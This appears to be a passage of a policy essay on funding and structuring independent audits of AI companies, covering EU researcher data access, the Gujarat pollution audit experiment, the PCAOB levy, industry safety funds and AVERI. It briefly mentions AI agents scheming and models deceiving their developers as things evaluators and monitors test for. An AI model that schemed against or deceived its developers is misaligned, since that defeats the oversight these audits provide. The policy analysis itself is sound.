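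The right to public data has produced more results, partly because the Commission has enforced it. In December 2025 it fined the social network X €120 million, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) describes the decision, which a US congressional committee made public. For the first five months, X had no defined process for assessing applications and approved none. In May 2024 its approval rate was 4.7%. Three employees worked part-time on the requests, and X often took more than a month to reply while giving applicants two weeks to respond.

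The Commission also ruled that X could not use its terms of service to ban qualified researchers from scraping (collecting public data automatically). This is close to a legal safe harbour, but the company has a duty to allow the scraping rather than volunteering to. X might still block a researcher's software, and the researcher would then have to prove that they qualified.

### Whether the right covers AI models

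On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act, making it the first AI chatbot subject to the Act's strictest rules, which will apply to it from January 2027. The Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can answer with or without searching the web.

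The Digital Services Act (DSA) designation clearly covers ChatGPT's search function, but it is less clear whether researchers can demand data about conversations that involve no search. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) suggests that the chat function could count as a system related to search, in which case OpenAI would have to assess its risks too. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* says the designation covers only the part that retrieves information.

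AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, has tried to use Article 40 to get data on how many people still visit websites after Google's search engine shows them an AI-written summary. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that the group is already using Article 40 access, which is hard to reconcile with Weller's statement that regulators had approved nobody.

Even read broadly, Article 40 would leave large gaps. Suppose Larch, the hypothetical evaluator, wanted to know how often ChatGPT's search answers sent people to fake banking websites. If it qualified as a research organisation, it could ask the Irish regulator for OpenAI's records from January. It could not use Article 40 to examine Claude, which the Commission has not designated. The article gives researchers data about a service, but it does not let them run their own tests on an unreleased model or one without safeguards.

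### How court-ordered disclosure differs

An American lawyer can use discovery to obtain a wider range of evidence than Article 40 offers, including emails and engineers' testimony. But in federal court, the complaint that starts the lawsuit must first contain enough facts to make a valid legal claim plausible, or the judge can dismiss it. The lawyer's requests for evidence must also be proportionate to what is at stake.

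The hardest part of a lawsuit is often starting it, because the best evidence of wrongdoing may be in records the lawyer hasn't seen yet. In principle, an Article 40 applicant needs only a good research question about a recognised risk, and doesn't have to accuse the company of anything or find someone it has harmed.

Courts have long experience with trade secrets. A judge can issue a protective order that limits who may read a document and what they may do with it. For the most sensitive material, the judge may limit access to the other side's outside lawyers and the experts they hire, so the client who brought the case never sees it. Anyone who leaks the material can be held in contempt of court.

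In November 2025 a judge in the *New York Times* case ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, so that the newspaper and other publishers could look for copied articles. OpenAI objected that this invaded its users' privacy, but another judge upheld the order in January 2026. No outside safety researcher is known to have obtained anything similar under Article 40.

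However, discovery is meant to decide a lawsuit rather than inform the public. If the publishers' lawyers hired Larch to analyse the conversations, it might find a danger unrelated to copyright and be forbidden to mention it. If the parties settled, most of the evidence could stay secret. Article 40, by contrast, requires researchers to publish their results, though usually without the underlying data. Goanta and Iamnitchi worry that other academics will be unable to check such work.

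### Misuse, secrets and cost

The companies' most serious objection to wider access is that criminals can pretend to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that a safe harbour would protect only people who had followed the rules, so anyone who misused a model could still lose their account or face a lawsuit. That is a good answer for tests of bias or copyright, where an impostor has little to gain, but a much weaker one for tests that might produce instructions for a biological weapon, because the impostor would still have the instructions after being punished. For those tests, it makes more sense to require researchers to get approval in advance, preferably from somebody other than the company.

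Trade secrets rarely justify refusing access, though they do justify controlling it carefully. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, a 2026 paper, describes leaks by outside evaluators as possible but unlikely. It suggests dividing up the evaluators' duties and using technical methods that protect private information. Courts and European regulators already have comparable tools.

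The paper also warns that outside access could strain companies' staff. So far, Article 40 has imposed little of this burden. The 49 applications came in over almost seven months and averaged about two for each of the roughly 25 services the Commission had designated. Regulators and applicants have done most of the work. Companies would have more to do if approvals became routine. Small companies might struggle, but the Act's strictest rules apply only to services with tens of millions of users.

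A safe harbour for testing public products would cost even less, since the researchers do the work. Companies would learn about flaws they might have missed, and would mainly give up the power to silence critics by closing their accounts.

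## Pooled funds, levies and mandatory audits

Researchers who test public products can work without a client. But inspecting an AI company from the inside takes months of skilled work, and the AI companies have the most money to pay for it. With a pooled fund, many companies pay into one account, and an independent body chooses the evaluators and pays them from it. A levy is a compulsory charge on an industry to fund its oversight. The best evidence that such arrangements can make auditors more honest comes from an experiment on factory pollution audits in India.

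### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered the plants most likely to pollute to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution and reported to the state regulator. Audit teams needed a certificate, which they could lose for filing false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

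Before the experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), the regulator, auditors and plants all told the researchers that these audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

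The researchers and the regulator tried a different system at 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half of the plants at random and changed the rules for them for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor, so the plant could not withhold the money.
- The fee was a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
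- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.

In the second year the researchers also linked pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To find out how much auditors normally lied, the researchers sent engineers to some of the other plants too. Auditors there had reported 84.5% of readings as within the legal limits, but only 55.7% of the engineers' readings were. The false readings tended to fall just under the limit, where they would not look suspicious. For airborne dust and soot, 73% of the auditors' readings were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings.

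Under the new system, the gap between auditors' and engineers' findings shrank from about 29 percentage points to about 5, and false reports of compliance fell by roughly 80%. Better auditors signing up does not fully explain the change, because some firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them.

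Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, a unit based on how much readings vary between plants. For one common measure of organic waste in water, that would be a drop of about 43 milligrams per litre, where the legal limit is 30.

Most of the improvement was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits did not clearly rise. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also make the average effect look larger. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

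The dirtiest plants had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the study, the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten. An AI evaluator's report would have less effect if nobody could penalise the company for what the report revealed.

### Why the parts are hard to separate

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, and 473 plants were too few to test each one separately. They also expected some of the changes to fail if introduced alone. If a central pool paid the auditors but plants still chose them, plants could keep looking for a lenient one. An assigned auditor whom nobody checked could take a bribe. If the fixed fee was too low, even an honest auditor would be tempted to skip some measurements.

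The study offers some clues about the separate effects. Reported pollution at the plants under the new system fell during the first year but jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped. Auditors whose work the engineers had recently checked also became more accurate at plants under the old rules. Both clues are weaker evidence than the main result because the researchers did not assign either change at random.

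An AI fund that copied only the central payment therefore might not get the same results. The repeat checks would be the hardest part to copy, because two honest evaluators may disagree about whether a model would deceive its developer, whereas two engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar numbers. If a second team reran a fifth of an evaluator's tests on the same version of the model, it would expose careless or invented results, but not an evaluator who had chosen easy tests. Paying evaluators a bonus for agreeing with the second team could make their work worse, because they would have a reason to guess what that team would conclude.

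The experiment also did not test who should run a pool that companies pay for. The researchers raised the money and made the assignments themselves, so the plants had no influence over either.

### A fund for assessing AI companies

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a pool for AI. The idea was inspired by an association that more than 20 German business owners founded to inspect and insure boilers after one exploded at a brewery in 1865. The association grew into the TÜV organisations, which now inspect cars and medical devices. Koivula and Tlaie want AI companies to set up something similar before a disaster happens.

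The proposed AI Assessment Fund would choose and pay the assessors. An independent nonprofit, advised by industry and civil society, would run the fund and set standards for assessors' experience and security. Assessors would have to stop working with a company after a set period, and could report interference through a protected channel.

Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Capital spending pays for long-lasting assets such as data centres and chips. Koivula and Tlaie gave a range of $19 billion to $100 billion for the top companies:

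| Yearly capital spending | Contribution at 0.05% |
|---|---|
| $19 billion | $9.5 million |
| $100 billion | $50 million |
| $180 billion | $90 million |

The last row is closer to the scale of spending in 2026. That February, Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors to expect capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion, though not all of that is for general-purpose AI.

Even the smaller contributions would be large by evaluators' standards. METR sought about $15 million from donors for 2026. If four companies paid $30 million each, the fund would have $120 million a year, eight times what METR sought. The fund would probably run out of qualified people to hire before it ran out of money. The companies could afford these contributions, since Anthropic alone expects to invest at least $200 million a year in its evaluation project with Accenture. Anthropic has also said it would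 prefer pooled or government funding.

One flaw in the formula is that capital spending covers what a company builds or buys, not what it rents. If one company built a $20 billion data centre and another rented the same computing power, only the first would pay $10 million into the fund. A percentage of all spending on computing would be fairer.

A bigger problem is that the fund would be voluntary. Koivula and Tlaie want it to penalise companies that retaliate against assessors, but a company that disliked the penalty could stop contributing. The money also would not give an assessor the right to see anything. Even in Gujarat, where the regulator could close a plant that failed to submit an audit, about 30% of the plants under the new system failed to submit one each year.

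### The AI Safety Fund

AI companies have already tried a small pooled fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million from its founding members (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) and four philanthropic donors (Jaan Tallinn, the Packard Foundation, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and Schmidt Sciences). Three of the four philanthropic donors have also supported METR, directly or through another fund.

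The Meridian Institute, a separate nonprofit, originally ran the fund, but the Forum took over when the institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the fund gave over $5 million to 11 new grantees, chosen from more than 100 proposals. The average grant was about $450,000, enough to employ one or two researchers for about a year at AI salaries. The recipients included Apollo Research, for monitors that detect scheming by AI agents, and Faculty, for automated tests of biological risks.

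The fund has made two rounds of grants. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page says the remaining money will go to "narrowly-scoped research projects" on urgent problems, and mentions no plan to refill the fund. Four of the world's richest AI companies and the other donors together gave about as much as the AI Assessment Fund would charge its smallest contributor for one year.

The AI Safety Fund pays for research, so it has never had to send an evaluator to inspect one of its contributors. If it did, who manages the fund would matter far more. Apollo refuses separate grants from companies it evaluates. A grant from a pool run by those companies' association is somewhat different, but it would be hard to justify to a sceptical reader. No one had to plan for the association to take over, because the independent administrator closed and the association was the obvious replacement.

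### How a compulsory levy works

The United States uses a levy to pay for oversight of financial auditors. After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that inspects audit firms' work and can fine them or bar them from auditing public companies.

Public companies pay most of the board's budget through a yearly "accounting support fee", and firms that trade shares for their customers pay the rest. Each public company's share depends on its market value. If public companies had to pay $300 million in total, a company worth 1% of the market would pay $3 million. A company can't refuse to pay because it disliked an inspection. The board prepares its own budget, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, has to approve it.

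This fee pays for the PCAOB to check auditors, not for the audits. A company's directors still choose its auditor, and the company pays the bill. The fee therefore protects the PCAOB from the companies but does little to stop an auditor from worrying about losing a client. An AI levy could pay for both the evaluations and the body that checks them, which would be closer to the Gujarat system.

The levy did not protect the PCAOB from politicians. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board and given its duties to the SEC. The Senate dropped that part because it broke the rules for budget bills. In July the board's chair, Erica Williams, left after the SEC's new chairman asked her to resign. The levy spares the board the annual vote in Congress that threatens the Legal Services Corporation, but the SEC can still replace its members and reduce its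 budget.

### Who has to hire an auditor

A fund or levy would pay for evaluations, but companies also need a reason to undergo them. Some laws now provide one, but promises from governments and companies outnumber those laws.

| Rule or promise | Binding? | Who chooses the evaluator? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | The Act is binding, but signing the code is voluntary | Usually the company, though the European Commission can appoint its own experts |
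| Illinois law of 2026 | Yes, with yearly audits from 2028 | The company |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, but it requires no audit | The company, if it wants one |
| White House accord | No | The company |

Companies can comply with the European Union's AI Act by following its code of practice for general-purpose AI, though this is only one way to do so. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, notes that the Act does not explicitly require audits of companies' own testing, but that the code calls for developers of the riskiest models to give outside evaluators free access. The code allows exceptions, for example when a company has searched for a qualified evaluator without finding one. Free access does not cover evaluators' staff costs, so the work still needs funding.

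Some American state bills would have the state license private "independent verification organisations" to assess AI companies. A California bill introduced in 2025, SB 813, would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. Such protection would create plenty of demand for certification. But if developers could choose among the licensed organisations, they would have a reason to look for the easiest certificate, and the organisations would have a reason to offer it. Licensing might not prevent this, since Gujarat's auditors were also licensed.

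In September 2026 six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on what his administration calls "super intelligence". They agreed to four layers of safety measures, including independent audits. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) describes the accord as "morally binding", while a summary of its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, Axios, 2026) ends with "police yourselves". Trump also planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

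The accord originally had no deadlines. In December the White House announced that the signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) would each hire an external auditor by the end of the year. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

The order of the other deadlines is also odd. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place, a month after they hire their auditors. An auditor could use that month to learn how the company works. But if the company writes the standards, the audit may show only that it follows its own rules, even if they are weak.

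Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026. The Next Web reported that the call promises outside testing "where appropriate" and sets no deadlines. It is voluntary, so a company that agreed to a test could presumably also choose the tester.

Businesses could create demand for audits without a law. Miles Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI as a policy researcher and adviser, told Kahn that large customers, investors and insurers might insist on audits before they buy, invest or offer cover. An insurer has good reason to want an honest audit, because it loses money if it underestimates the danger. But Koivula and Tlaie warn that AI risks could be global, which would make them harder to insure than car accidents. They also think insurance would work better if the law made it clearer who must pay for harm an AI system causes. Until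 then, a company might find it cheaper to go without insurance than to undergo a demanding audit.

### AVERI's proposal

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that Brundage launched publicly in January 2026, hopes to turn this scattered demand into a system of audits. It mostly studies and promotes audits, though it also plans a few pilots with companies. Brundage expects accounting firms, testing companies and start-ups to do most of the auditing.

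In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes an audit in which outsiders check whether a company's claims about safety and security are true, and judge its systems and practices against a recognised standard. The auditors would need secure access to unpublished company information. In the podcast *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026), he argues for shifting the focus of audits away from individual models, because a model can pass every test while the company that built it neglects security or ignores its employees' warnings.

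*Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper that AVERI released at its launch, grades audits from Level 1 to Level 4 according to how much confidence they justify. Level 1 resembles most outside testing today, in which evaluators have limited access. Countries could rely on Level 4 audits to check that each other's companies were obeying an international treaty. The levels would help readers because evaluators can now use the word "audit" for both two weeks spent with a public model and a year spent inside the company.

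Because so few people have all the skills for this work, Brundage suggests mixed teams drawn from, for example, an accounting firm, a cybersecurity company, an AI safety nonprofit and a university. He also worries about auditors "churning out zillions of low-grade audits" to make money and meet unrealistic deadlines. That could easily happen if six companies all had to find an auditor by 31 December.

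To maintain quality, he proposes a "PCAOB-for-AI" that could fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation. It would pay its staff more than the government does but remain democratically accountable. This would be an improvement, though companies could still choose and pay their auditors. Gujarat's regulator could already withdraw an auditor's certificate, but it distrusted the audits so much that it usually reviewed them only as a formality. The threat of withdrawal became more believable when engineers began repeating the auditors' measurements. A PCAOB for AI would likewise need the staff and access to repeat some of the auditors' tests.

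AVERI itself depends on donors. At launch it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it sought to support 14 staff for two years, or about $6.5 million a year. Its funders include Halcyon Futures and Coefficient Giving, which also supports Epoch AI. No donor provides a majority of the money.

AVERI is less strict than METR about donations from the AI industry. It accepts gifts from current and former employees of AI companies as long as they are not executives. Brundage says these employees "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. He may well be right, but some of them probably still own shares in the companies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have also offered AVERI free use of their models.

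Another donor, the AI Underwriting Company, sells insurance for AI and writes standards that auditors could check companies against. It would gain if audits became common, as would the firms that sell audits. These conflicts of interest matter less for AVERI than they would for an auditor, because anyone can read AVERI's proposals and disagree with them. They would matter more if AVERI's pilot projects led to published judgements about the companies that had offered it free credits.

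### Would industry capture the fund?

The main objection to a pooled fund is that AI companies would control its board. They would provide most of the money and many of the experts, and care more than anyone else about its decisions. They could then influence the body that chooses all the evaluators, rather than influencing each evaluator separately.

Suppose five companies voluntarily gave a fund a total of $100 million a year, and the largest gave $40 million of it. The fund sends Larch, the hypothetical evaluator with eight staff, to inspect that company, and Larch writes a damaging report. The company says it will stop contributing unless the fund sends someone else next time. The fund's board must then choose between standing by Larch, which costs $4 million a year, and keeping 40% of its budget. Even a board with no ties to the industry would find that difficult. Under a levy, the company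 would owe the $40 million whichever evaluator the fund sent.

Random assignment would protect Larch further, because the board could not quietly stop choosing it. A draw works less well when only three evaluators know how to test for a particular danger, but it still prevents the company from picking the friendliest of the three. The board would still decide who was eligible, and it could exclude Larch without mentioning the report by requiring ten years' auditing experience and a large insurance policy. Eligibility rules therefore need at least as much public scrutiny as the choice of evaluator.

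The law that created the PCAOB offers a partial solution. Exactly two of the board's five members must be, or have been, certified accountants, so the profession can contribute its knowledge but can't outvote the other members. A fund for AI evaluation could follow the same principle and bar from its board anyone who works for a contributor or owns its shares. Qualified members would be hard to find, since so many people who understand the most capable models have worked at the companies that build them. Some of these people could advise the board without a vote.

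Defenders of a fund can also point out that AI companies now choose most of their own evaluators. A board with two industry members out of seven would give a company less influence than that unless the board became very compliant. This is a good argument for replacing direct payment with a pool.

The case for making the pool the only source of money is weaker. An evaluator who loses one client today can look for another, but one excluded by the fund would lose all of them at once. Charles Halpern had the same worry about a national fund for public interest law. Foundations and governments would still need to pay some evaluators directly, including to repeat the work of those the fund had chosen. In Gujarat, the engineers who repeated the auditors' checks came from colleges that were not allowed to audit those plants, so they were not competing with the auditors for work.
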